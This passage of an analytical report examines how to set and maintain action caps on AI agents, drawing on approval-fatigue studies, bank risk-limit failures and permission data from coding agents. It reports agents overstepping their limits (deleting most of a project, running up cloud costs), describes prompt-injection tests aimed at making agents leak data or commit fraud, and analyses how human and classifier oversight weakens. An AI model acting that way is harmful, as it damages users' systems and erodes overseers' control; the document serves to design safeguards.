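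When the first action does all the harm, as in the PocketOS deletion, the loss is the same under every cap that lets the agent act at all. Its size doesn't affect which cap is cheapest, so a company should leave it out of the calculation.

The loss can also keep growing after the agent has stopped. Wiggers describes a case from May 2026 in which an agent set up oversized cloud infrastructure that cost $6,531 in 24 hours. Cloud customers typically pay for a server by the hour or second until somebody shuts it down, so the loss from each request depends on the server's size and how long it runs. An action cap could have limited the number of servers but not their price. InfoQ recommends giving each agent its own cloud account, with a rule that blocks large servers.

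Model calls also vary in cost. In Khan's test, agent software that limits the number of steps ran a retry loop with a spending limit of about half a cent. With Anthropic's model, the overshoot reached 1,395% of the spending limit, because a step limit doesn't account for the cost of each step. A company worried mainly about money should cap spending directly, alongside any cap on actions.

### Half-finished jobs and retries

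The formula also assigns every false trip the same cost, but the actual cost depends on what the agent was doing when it stopped. A session that reaches 1,438 calls in TraceLab has used about $134 of model time at the average price. If the trip discards that work, it costs $174, not $40, and the daily cost of the p99 cap at $2 an action rises from $688 to about $2,030. The daily cost of the p90 cap also rises, to about $5,690, so the p99 cap is still cheaper.

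A half-finished job can do harm. If an agent moves money by taking it from one account and then adding it to another, a cap that trips between those two actions leaves the books wrong. Software can avoid this by treating the pair as one action, or by letting the agent finish a step before it stops. Agent toolkits don't always provide for this. According to Khan, when a user asked how OpenAI's toolkit could stop gracefully at its turn limit, a maintainer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now."

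Retries can make a mistaken stop more harmful. If a legitimate job needs 2,000 calls and the cap is 1,438, the job will fail every time it starts from the beginning. A program that automatically tries three times will use 4,314 calls without finishing the job, and it may repeat harmless updates or, worse, refunds. Retrying makes more sense when the number of calls varies by chance, as token use did in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The company should therefore check whether a stopped job was repeating itself or making progress before anyone restarts it.

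Even software developers can misjudge how much a normal job needs. Khan's catalog includes an example from the documentation of Pydantic AI, another agent toolkit, that failed because it exceeded its own default token limit. The limit would have stopped legitimate work on the first run for anyone who followed the instructions.

### Starting from the largest tolerable loss

A company that can't estimate the runaway rate can set a cap by dividing the largest loss it could accept from one runaway by the loss per action. If it could accept a loss of $10,000, the cap is 5,000 actions when each one costs $2, or 200 when each costs $50. A burst allowance can be set the same way.

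The method needs a pessimistic estimate of the loss per action, since an average would leave the company exposed to an unusually harmful runaway. It also has to allow for faults that several agents share. If 20 agents could fail together, the company should divide its $10,000 among them, which allows each agent 250 actions at $2 per action.

The tolerable loss divided by the loss per action is the highest acceptable cap, but a lower one may be cheaper. The company in the example can tolerate a loss of $10,000 from any one runaway. At $2 an action, that allows 5,000 actions, but the cheapest cap on the TraceLab curve is about 1,760, so the company should use 1,760. At $50 an action, the cheapest cap is 380, which would allow a loss of $19,000, so the company should use 200 instead. About 87 legitimate sessions a day would then trip the cap, and the average total cost would be about $4,480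 a day, compared with $3,620 at the cheapest cap. The company would be paying about $860 a day more to stay within its $10,000 limit.

If that seems too much, the company can reduce the loss per action instead of raising the cap. For example, it could hold refunds for an hour so staff could cancel the wrong ones. If this lowered the average loss from $50 to $10, and the worst case with it, the tolerable cap would rise from 200 to 1,000.

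## Whether human approval of higher caps wears them away

With a cap of 200 actions per session, the example company has about 87 false trips a day. Each time, somebody has to decide whether to let the session continue and whether to raise the cap. The calculations so far assume that this person recognizes a runaway and stops it.

There is good reason to expect a person to do this well. The supervisor of the records agent knows that it is month end, can open the file of changes and can compare a few updates with the customers' forms. If a fault is making every update wrong, the supervisor will see it in the first comparison. If it spoils one update in five, the supervisor has an 89% chance of finding at least one error in ten comparisons.

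Human approval may become a weaker check after a hundred requests for a higher cap. Nearly all of the requests are legitimate, each asks for only a little more than the current cap, and each increase becomes the starting point for the next. The reviewer may gradually stop checking them, or may check each one carefully and still approve a series of increases that nobody would have approved all at once.

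### How small increases add up

A cap that starts at $N_0$ and rises by a fraction $g$ each month reaches this level after $t$ months:

$$N_t = N_0(1 + g)^t$$

A cap of 40 updates an hour that rises 20% a month reaches 40 × 1.2¹², or about 357, after a year.

| Months | Cap per hour | Wrong updates if nobody looks for ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 400 |
| 3 | 69 | 690 |
| 6 | 119 | 1,190 |
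| 12 | 357 | 3,570 |
| 23 | 2,650 | 26,500 |

The tight cap passes the loose cap of 2,500 an hour in just under two years. If the agent's normal work grows by 20% in the first year, from 20 updates an hour to 24, the tight cap rises that year from twice normal use to about 15 times normal use.

Any one of these increases can be sensible. The first allows eight more updates an hour, which means 80 more wrong records in a ten-hour fault. At two minutes each, correcting them takes under three hours. If such a fault happens once a year, the increase adds about 13 minutes of work a month on average, and a single false trip can easily waste more than that. The twelfth increase allows 59 more updates an hour, which is more than the whole original cap, and adds about 100 minutes of work a month. It also saves less time on false trips, because a cap that high rarely trips. But a reviewer who sees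 only "up 20%" can't tell the twelfth request from the first.

People also ask only for higher caps, because they complain when a cap stops their work but rarely when it is too loose. If the company raises the cap to fit every legitimate burst that trips it, the cap will end up at the size of the agent's largest burst to date.

Even temporary increases can become permanent when the company recalculates the cap. Only about seven hours in a month lie above the p99, so if staff grant temporary increases for ten hours and the agent uses them, the new p99 will be one of those ten hours. Excluding those hours would bias the record downward, since the work was legitimate. A better solution is to treat the work that needed the increases as a separate type with its own record and cap, as the company does for the month-end run.

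### How closely people look

These studies concern people who approve an agent's actions or code, not people who approve higher caps. In both tasks, a person sees a long series of mostly harmless requests and has to notice the rare bad one. But a cap increase usually comes up less often and affects more actions, so the results may not carry over.

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show whether they are paying attention. The p99 cap in the earlier example produced about 100 false trips for each true one, so even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the requests to continue. To test reviewers' attention, somebody has to plant a bad request and see who stops it.

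Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so they added little to it.

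The testers also got worse as prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is already poor, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The testers also had no projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Anthropic was preparing to make auto mode the default when it published the result.

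Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Standing permissions may be a closer match for cap increases, because each one widens what an agent can do from then on. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic says 5% had rules that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much. The share with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures show that people were gradually removing a control, but not whether they were wrong to do so.

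Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same drift in people who review code for public software projects. They analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents over about seven months in 2025. With the reviews ordered by the reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

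The rise may partly reflect differences between people who reviewed a lot and people who reviewed a little. Comparing the first and second halves of each person's reviews avoids most of that problem and shows a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Among the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change. The agents' pull requests did not get shorter over the period, so easier reviews probably don't explain the rise.

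Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. People tend to understate such habits, so the true shares may be higher. One interviewee described seeing similar requests repeatedly until "I stopped caring", and another described skipping review entirely three hours before a deadline.

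Time pressure is a particular problem for caps because a cap trips when the agent is unusually busy, and the people waiting for its work are often busy then too. For example, the supervisor who has to approve the month-end run probably also has to close the month's accounts that afternoon.

### When more review makes things worse

If attention runs out, a tighter cap can weaken the review that is supposed to back it up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect. The simulation used 125 invented agent actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge, which Turan had labeled as safe or dangerous. Software scored each action for risk, let the low scores through and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer. The chance that the reviewer caught a dangerous action depended on how many reviews, $\ell$, had come before:

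$$r(\ell) = \max(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\; \ell - C))$$

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first $C$ reviews. Its reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan tried three values of $C$ and, for each, varied the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity, *C* | Best share to send | Danger let through at the best share | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
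|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, sending everything to the reviewer was worse than sending about two-thirds. But this was a simulation with no real people, and the result follows from its assumed fatigue curve. A reviewer who never tired would do best by seeing everything. Turan presents the simulation as a reason to run a human study. Anthropic's testers suggest that its starting assumption, that a fresh reviewer catches everything, is far too optimistic.

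The curve is still useful for seeing how a cap affects its reviewers. In the earlier example with 1,000 sessions a day, the p99 cap produced ten false trips a day and the p90 cap produced 100. Suppose one person with a capacity of 25 reviews them all. That person never gets tired with the p99 cap, but with the p90 cap average reliability falls to about 56%, so the reviewer would release almost half of the runaways that cap had caught.

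The tighter cap may still allow fewer harmful actions, because a runaway that the reviewer releases will soon trip the cap again. If each review has a chance $q$ of catching the fault, and each approval releases only one more batch of $N$ actions, the runaway makes $N \div q$ harmful actions on average. For the p90 cap of 176, that is about 317 actions if reviews catch the fault 56% of the time, and about 1,290 at the testers' 13.6%. Both are below the 1,438 actions that the p99 cap allows before its first review.

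This protection depends on the reviewer checking each batch afresh for the fault, but a person who has just approved one batch will often approve an identical one. It also depends on the approval releasing a batch without raising the cap. If the reviewer responds to the first trip by raising the cap to 5,000, the damage may be done before there is a second review.

### Reasons to think people adapt

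Rising approval rates don't prove that reviewers have become careless, because reviewers should approve more code if the code gets better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that all four main agents in their data received updates during 2025, and that their study had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code.

Yu and colleagues consider habit the more likely explanation, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That is weak evidence, since good code gives a reviewer less to comment on. They also found that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. That drop makes it unlikely that reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, but one would also expect it if agents were improving and people weren't.

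Anthropic found a more encouraging pattern in its February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which are typical signs of a runaway.

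The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". This reading is plausible, because users who turn off approval for each action can no longer stop the agent by refusing, only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if users paid no more attention than before. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, so the habit is common. But an action cap matters most when nobody is watching the agent, and then nobody can interrupt it.

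People also seem to pay more attention to some kinds of request than others. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject only 3% of single permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. Many of them probably reject a plan because they want a different approach, not because it is dangerous, but users who reject that many plans must be reading them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others.

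A company can present a request for a higher cap as either a prompt or a plan. Approvers will probably treat "Agent has reached 40 updates. Continue?" like any other prompt. A request that gives the number of updates, the reason for them, the source file and a sample of ten changes is more like a plan.

### What two banks did with their limits

Banks have set numerical limits on risky activity for decades, and regulators have examined in detail what happened when some of them failed. Two cases involve such limits directly, unlike the studies of prompts and code.

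In 2012, traders in the London office of JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) describes how the traders' unit, the Chief Investment Office, treated its risk limits. One limit set a $5 million maximum on the loss the unit would suffer if the cost of this insurance moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. The unit first exceeded the limit on 6 January, when that potential loss was $5.8 million. It was $18.7 million by 9 February and about $59 million, or 1,074% over the limit, by 17 April.

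Risk managers suggested temporarily raising the limit to $20 million, $25 million or $30 million. The bank never approved an increase, but it didn't make the traders reduce their positions either. The February figure would have been within a $20 million limit, but by mid-April the figure was almost twice the highest proposed limit. The head of the unit called the existing limit "old and outdated". JPMorgan staff told the subcommittee that the unit's limits were meant to prompt discussion and were not "hard stops".

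The bank did temporarily raise a different limit, on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In late January, while the unit was over that limit, the bank also adopted a new way of calculating the figure that made the risk look smaller, then failed to lower the limit to match. According to a passage of the subcommittee's report quoted by Common Dreams (2013), these breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the relevant risk limit".

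Changing what the software counts can loosen a cap as much as raising the number can. A company could leave its records agent's cap at 40 actions an hour but stop counting retries, or count each batch of 50 updates as one action. With batches counted this way, the agent could change up to 2,000 records an hour. A change in what the software counts therefore needs the same approval as a change in the cap.

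In the second case, on 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a pop-up window listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down, and that the trader overrode every warning the system allowed them to override.

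According to the Bank of England, 65 of the 711 alerts were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. They stopped $248 billion of the order. A second window then showed the total value of what was left, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Other controls suspended many of the remaining orders, but the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader canceled the rest, 14 minutes after placing the order. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it about £27.8 million.

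The trader's mistake is an example of approval fatigue within a single minute. Nobody could have considered each of the 646 soft warnings in one window. The second window is more troubling, because it contained only one question and displayed a number more than 3,000 times too large. Fewer requests and better information don't help if the person has already decided to proceed. A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, but its London desk did not have one.

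Citigroup also kept a higher limit in place after the reason for it had passed. When markets became volatile at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the bank loosened one of the controls that suspend live orders. The FCA found that it never reviewed whether the new level was still effective, although more than two years passed before the mistaken order.

Both cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show how often raising a limit causes harm. Banks presumably raise limits for good reasons every day. The cases do show that a limit can fail without anyone approving a series of increases, since JPMorgan's staff ignored their limits and Citigroup's staff forgot to restore one.

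### The European rule on overrides

The European Union regulates how firms restart systems and override limits in algorithmic trading. Under Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must count how many times an automated strategy has run. After a preset number of repeats, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The same article lets the firm override its own controls to send an order they have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk management staff must check the override, and a designated person must authorize it.

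The rule doesn't set the number, so a firm can still choose a cap that is too high from the start. But each permission covers only one trade, so an override can't quietly become the new limit. SEC staff guidance on the US market access rule is more flexible and lets brokers change a threshold after it trips if they document why.

For the records agent, the European approach would mean approving the 900 corrections after a product recall as one job and leaving the cap at 40 for everything else. This suits a recall better than the month-end run, which happens 12 times a year. If a company used the emergency procedure for routine work, its staff would learn to treat the procedure as routine, so the month-end run should keep its own scheduled cap.

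### Increases that expire

The simplest way to stop increases from compounding is to make each one end automatically. If every 20% increase lapses after a day, the cap never goes above 48. An end date would also have helped Citigroup. If the bank had loosened its control for three months in spring 2020, someone would have had to decide that summer whether to loosen it again.

If increases expire and the work really has grown, staff will have to ask for the same increase every day. Expiry keeps the cap from rising permanently, but reviewers will soon tire and approve the requests without looking. A reasonable compromise is to let the same increase recur a few times, then require someone to recalculate the cap after a fresh look at the record. This is a single, larger decision, and the person making it can also lower the cap.

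An end date on a higher cap works only if software restores the lower cap and enforces it, so that people can't ignore it. In March 2012, JPMorgan's firm-wide risk staff proposed a temporary limit increase that would have ended on March 31. On March 30, the Chief Investment Office was more than 900% over its existing limit.

### An approver who doesn't gain from the increase

At JPMorgan, the people who wanted a higher limit helped write the case for it. A risk officer in London sent a draft of the justification to Bruno Iksil, the trader who designed the strategy that broke the limit, and asked whether he agreed. At Merrill Lynch, senior managers in the business units had chosen many of the order limits that turned out to be far too high.

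The records company could have the team that needs the updates request a higher cap, and have the people who would repair wrong updates decide whether to approve it. Those people have a reason to refuse a bad request but little reason to approve a good one, since delays don't hurt them. A deadline for responding, or a record of how much legitimate work each refusal held up, would keep them from refusing everything.

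An approver can be formally independent of the team that wants a higher cap and still side with it. Peter Weiland, who led market risk management in JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, was not a trader, but he worked in the unit whose trading he was supposed to check, and he criticized the limit and recommended raising it. An outsider may also know too little about the agent's work to judge a request and may approve whatever the team asks for, so the request needs to include evidence that an outsider can check, such as the number of customers who reported a change.

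### A limit on the total increase

A company can also set a ceiling that the cap can't exceed, however many increases people approve. Like a burst allowance, the ceiling is based on how much damage the company could repair. With the earlier figures of 300 repairable records and a two-hour response, the ceiling is 150 an hour. At 20% a month, the first seven increases would take the cap from 40 to about 143. The eighth would take it to 172, so the software would block it.

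Someone senior could still raise the ceiling, but they would have to either admit that the company will now accept more damage or find a way to repair records faster. The ceiling also protects against a reviewer who has stopped paying attention, which an end date or an independent approver may not do.

Every request for a cap below the ceiling should show the original cap beside the proposed one. An increase from 297 to 357 seems modest, but a reviewer who sees that the cap was 40 last January has reason to ask why it has grown so much.

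This record would also help a company that wants software to learn from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because people also click "allow" out of habit or because they are tired or in a hurry. If a program raised the cap whenever a reviewer had approved ten increases in a row, one tired reviewer could raise it for the whole company.

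### Fewer and larger decisions

If the records agent's cap released work in batches of 40, the month-end run would need 49 approvals after the first batch. After about that many approvals, Anthropic's testers were blocking only 5% of dangerous commands. Approving the whole run at once would be much less tiring, but a mistaken approval would release 2,000 wrong updates instead of 40.

Approving the whole run once can protect more records than approving each batch, if the reviewer checks carefully. Suppose a fault affects the whole run, and a tired reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing it at each batch. If the chances are independent, the fault spoils about 740 records on average before the reviewer stops it. A single approval at the start does better on average only if the reviewer catches the fault at least 63% of the time. Glancing at a summary won't catch that many faults, but the reviewer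 probably will by comparing ten updates with the customers' forms, a check that is practical for one approval but that nobody would repeat for 49.

Reducing the number of requests isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who don't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

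The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that used them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided each action individually blocked 60%. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, a person had approved 133. The size of the gap is uncertain because Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and the stakes were imaginary. But people with fewer prompts clearly didn't use the spare attention to refuse more. This suggests settling as much as possible about caps in advance, with a scheduled allowance for the month-end run and a hard ceiling for everything, so that "ask" covers only the cases that need it.

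### Checking the reviewers

Some remedies aim to keep reviewers alert. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing automated systems gradually weakens the skills and attention it requires. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognize fatigue and deliberately adding steps that slow them down enough to think. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking any long run of approvals by one person. These proposals come from research on related problems, and neither group tested them on agents.

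Adding friction to every approval can backfire. A reviewer who has to type a reason for each of ten false trips a day will soon be pasting the same sentence. It makes more sense to add friction only to permanent increases, which should be rare.

A company can test its own reviewers by copying Anthropic's method. The software could occasionally present a request based on a past fault, with the approval button disconnected so that approving it does nothing. Reviewers rarely see a real runaway, so the planted requests would also give them practice. Twenty would be enough for a rough estimate. If the reviewers caught only three, their true catch rate would very likely be below 40%, and the company should choose a cap whose damage it could bear even if they approved every request.

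## Whether competition loosens caps, and what is lost

Competition can also push suppliers to raise caps. Customers notice whenever a cap stops legitimate work but rarely see an agent run out of control, so an agent with loose caps seems better until something goes wrong.

Suppose a customer runs 20 sessions a day and tries two agents for 30 days each. Both behave like the coding agents in the worked example, with one runaway in every 10,000 sessions, but one supplier caps sessions at 176 calls and the other at 1,438. Over each agent's 600 sessions, the tight cap causes about 60 false trips and the loose cap about six. At $40 per false trip, the tight cap costs the customer $2,400 and the loose cap $240. The customer has about a 6% chance of seeing a runaway in each trial.

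If each harmful action costs $50, the tight cap is cheaper on average, at about $2,930 a month including runaways, compared with $4,550 for the loose cap. But nearly all of the loose cap's cost comes from rare runaways that do about $72,000 of damage each. In 94% of trials, the customer sees only that the loose cap saved $2,160, and will probably choose the agent that costs more in the long run.

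A manager comparing two teams within a company can make the same mistake. The delays caused by a tight cap show up in output every week, while a team running 20 sessions a day would go 500 days on average before a runaway.

The argument depends on runaways being rare. If one session in 100 became a runaway, the customer would see about six a month, and competition would favor the tighter cap.

### Safety caps and usage quotas

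Providers also compete by raising usage quotas, which limit how much of a provider's computing capacity each customer can use. Raising a quota doesn't require anyone to accept a greater risk of damage, so a higher quota isn't evidence that competition has weakened a safety control.

A quota can still act as a safety cap by accident. If the records agent had no action cap but its plan allowed only 5,000 updates a day, the fault that makes 100 wrong updates a minute would stop after 50 minutes. If the provider doubled the quota to attract customers, the damage would double too, and the company might not notice that it had lost protection. The company can avoid this by setting its own action cap below the quota.

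### How people avoid friction

Users loosen controls without any help from a supplier. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The 25% figure counts sessions, so a small group of heavy users could account for much of it. It also doesn't separate sessions on a disposable test machine from those on a laptop full of personal files.

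Automatic approval, nicknamed "YOLO mode", lets an agent act without asking, and it often plays a part when agents damage files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They confirmed harm in 158 of the reports and classed the rest as demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 of the 290 reports, while failings in the software around the model contributed to 218. Some reports had more than one cause.

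Those 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. This comparison can't rule out that switching off prompts adds danger, because only 97 of the reports concern Claude Code and nobody knows how many accidents went unreported with prompts on or off.

Zhong and colleagues found that strict rules block legitimate work and lead users to bypass them. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. A supplier's tight action cap would likewise protect only the customers who left it on.

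### A supplier changes its default

Anthropic responded to this behavior by removing most of the prompts. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode, and Anthropic stopped charging those customers for the classifier's tokens. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it.

Enterprise customers, and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider, still had to opt in to auto mode. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month. On 22 October, it said enterprise administrators would get an email before the default changed. Individual users had less warning, but they have fewer systems for an agent to damage.

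Anthropic says auto mode users at the team and enterprise customers that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests. These customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been faster already or had work that suited it better. A count of pull requests also doesn't measure the quality of the extra code. Anthropic could get a better estimate by turning auto mode on for a random half of the teams willing to try it.

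Even a weak estimate of extra output can help sell a product, because customers can easily imagine shipping 25% more code. It is much harder to sell a product on the accidents it prevents.

But Anthropic changed who approves each action, citing approval fatigue and its own safety tests, so this isn't a case of a company raising an action cap to keep up with a rival. Showing that competition had loosened a cap would require something like an internal message that gave a rival's higher limit or a team's delivery target as the reason for the increase.

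### When a looser limit is a correction

Anthropic argues that the new default makes its customers safer, and its comparison of the classifier with human reviewers supports this. Replacing a poor check with a better one can reduce both friction and harm. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. Auto mode gave those engineers tighter control than they would otherwise have had.

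Suppliers can also compete on safety. Anthropic's announcement included a comparison with OpenAI's Codex that Anthropic had commissioned from a testing company, Trajectory Labs. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using hidden instructions to try to make an agent do things like leak data or commit fraud. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. About 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode, though OpenAI has since updated that mode.

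Without the classifier, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, so auto mode had little left to catch. This supports the view that more reliable agents need fewer restrictions, at least against attacks. However, action caps exist mostly to stop an agent that hasn't noticed a loop or a bad line of data, and noticing those is a different skill from resisting an attacker.

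A supplier can also make each action less harmful. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. The agent can undo its own mistakes but can't accept its own changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. They noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks where it was hidden, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. A cap on file changes could safely be higher with this system than without it.

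On the curve fitted to the coding sessions, a supplier is right to triple its cap if runaways have become a tenth as common. If it triples the cap because a rival did, and its agents have not become more reliable, each runaway can do three times the damage and the only gain is fewer false trips.

### The UK's contactless payment limit

British banks and regulators have repeatedly raised the limit on contactless card payments for convenience, and the fraud figures give some idea of the effect. Shoppers can tap a card to pay up to a set amount without typing a PIN. Above that amount they must enter it, so the limit works like a soft cap that barely inconveniences a legitimate shopper who reaches it.

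Before April 2020, the usual limit on a contactless payment was £30, according to the FCA's *Contactless Payment Limits* (2025). The banks had set it themselves, below a legal maximum of about £45. The financial news site Finextra reports that the limit rose to £45 in 2020, during the pandemic. The consumer group Which? (2021) reports that the Treasury and the FCA decided in March 2021 to raise it to £100, partly to help the economy recover, and that shops began accepting the higher amount on 15 October.

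| Period | Limit per payment | Contactless fraud per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2019 | £30 | 2.7p |
| Early 2020 | £30, then £45 | Under 2p |
| First half of 2022 | £100 | 1.5p |
| 2024 | £100 | 1.3p |
| First half of 2025 | £100 | 1.2p |

The figures for 2019 and 2022 come from a Treasury answer to Parliament, republished by Parallel Parliament. The later period appears to be the first half of 2022, for which the Treasury's totals of £15.4 million of fraud on £117 billion of spending work out nearer 1.3p per £100. Which? reported the figures for early 2020 and 2025. The 2024 figure is from the FCA's *Quarterly Consultation CP25/24* (2025).

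The fraud rate roughly halved while the limit more than tripled. Total losses still grew as people tapped their cards more often. Losses reached £41.5 million in 2023, up 19% in a year, and £46.8 million in 2025, according to Computer Weekly.

The falling rate doesn't show that the higher limit was harmless. Fraud on all UK cards also fell, from 8.4p per £100 in 2019 to 6p in 2022, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. Banks were probably getting better at detecting fraud in general, and contactless fraud might have fallen further if the limit had stayed at £30.

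Losses from lost and stolen cards rose by 30% in 2022, the first full year of the £100 limit, from £77.2 million to £100.2 million. The higher limit may have contributed, but losses were £94.8 million in 2019, and thieves may have had more chances in 2022 once people started going out again. The figures also include cash withdrawals and purchases with a PIN, so they can't isolate the effect of the limit.

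Soon after the contactless limit rose to £100, the FCA said that confidential data from a card company showed no visible effect on fraud. But it was too early to tell, because shops needed time to update their terminals. FF News, a financial technology site, reports that the average contactless payment rose only from £11.86 in September 2021 to £12.27 in October, before reaching £15.30 in December.

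In 2025, the FCA estimated that fraud could increase by up to £31.3 million a year, or 131%, if every bank raised its limit to £150. It based this estimate on how banks and criminals had reacted when the limit rose in 2021. The FCA chose pessimistic assumptions and considered this outcome very unlikely. Still, an estimate that large suggests that the 2021 increase had some effect on fraud.

### What happened when banks could choose

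The FCA nevertheless decided to let banks set their own limits. Its reasons in March 2025 included inflation, better fraud detection and the spread of phone payments, which have no such limit because the phone checks who is paying. The government had also asked regulators to support economic growth.

The FCA's *Handbook Notice No 136* (2025) reports that 84% of the members of the public who responded opposed the final proposal, many because they feared more fraud. The FCA replied that banks would probably be cautious, since they must refund customers for unauthorized payments and so pay for most of the fraud that a higher limit allows. Since 19 March 2026, banks have been able to skip the PIN for any payment they judge to be low-risk. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, the FCA's guidance warns that a significant rise in fraud could indicate that a firm is processing payments outside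 this exemption.

Competition does not always loosen caps. City AM's *Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers* reported that banks had not used those powers to raise their limits. None of the banks Which? asked planned to let customers go above £100, although most were keeping their limits under review.

Liability probably explains part of this restraint, but the banks also had little to gain. More than 90% of contactless payments are below £50, so few customers reach the cap. A bank that raised its limit alone would gain even less, because many shop terminals decline contactless card payments above £100 whatever the bank allows. UK Finance told the FCA that its members saw little economic benefit in a higher limit and worried that it would encourage card theft. Most wanted to keep a common limit for single payments.

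A supplier of AI agents is less able to resist pressure to loosen its caps. The customer with 20 sessions a day would hit even a p99 cap about every five days, and the supplier can raise the cap on its own. It also may not have to pay for the damage.

### Making somebody pay for the harm

Suppose a supplier bears the full cost of false trips, because annoyed customers leave, but only a tenth of the cost of harmful actions. If each action does $50 of harm, the supplier will set its cap as if the harm were $5. On the same curve as before, that gives a cap of about 1,140 calls instead of 380. At 1,000 sessions a day, the higher cap saves the supplier about $820 a day but adds about $2,600 a day to the total cost.

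If the supplier had to pay for all the harm, it would choose 380. But a customer who never paid for any of it would have less reason to clean up bad data or check the agent's work, so a contract might sensibly leave some of the loss with the customer. Much of the harm agents can do is also harder to refund than card fraud, because something like a leaked medical record has no obvious price.

Insurance could also help customers compare caps. An insurer that covers many companies will see enough runaways to estimate their frequency, even if a given customer sees none. For the customer with 20 sessions a day, the average loss from runaways is about $530 a month under the tight cap and $4,310 under the loose one. If premiums reflected this, the loose cap would raise the premium by about $3,780 a month and save only $2,160 in false trips.

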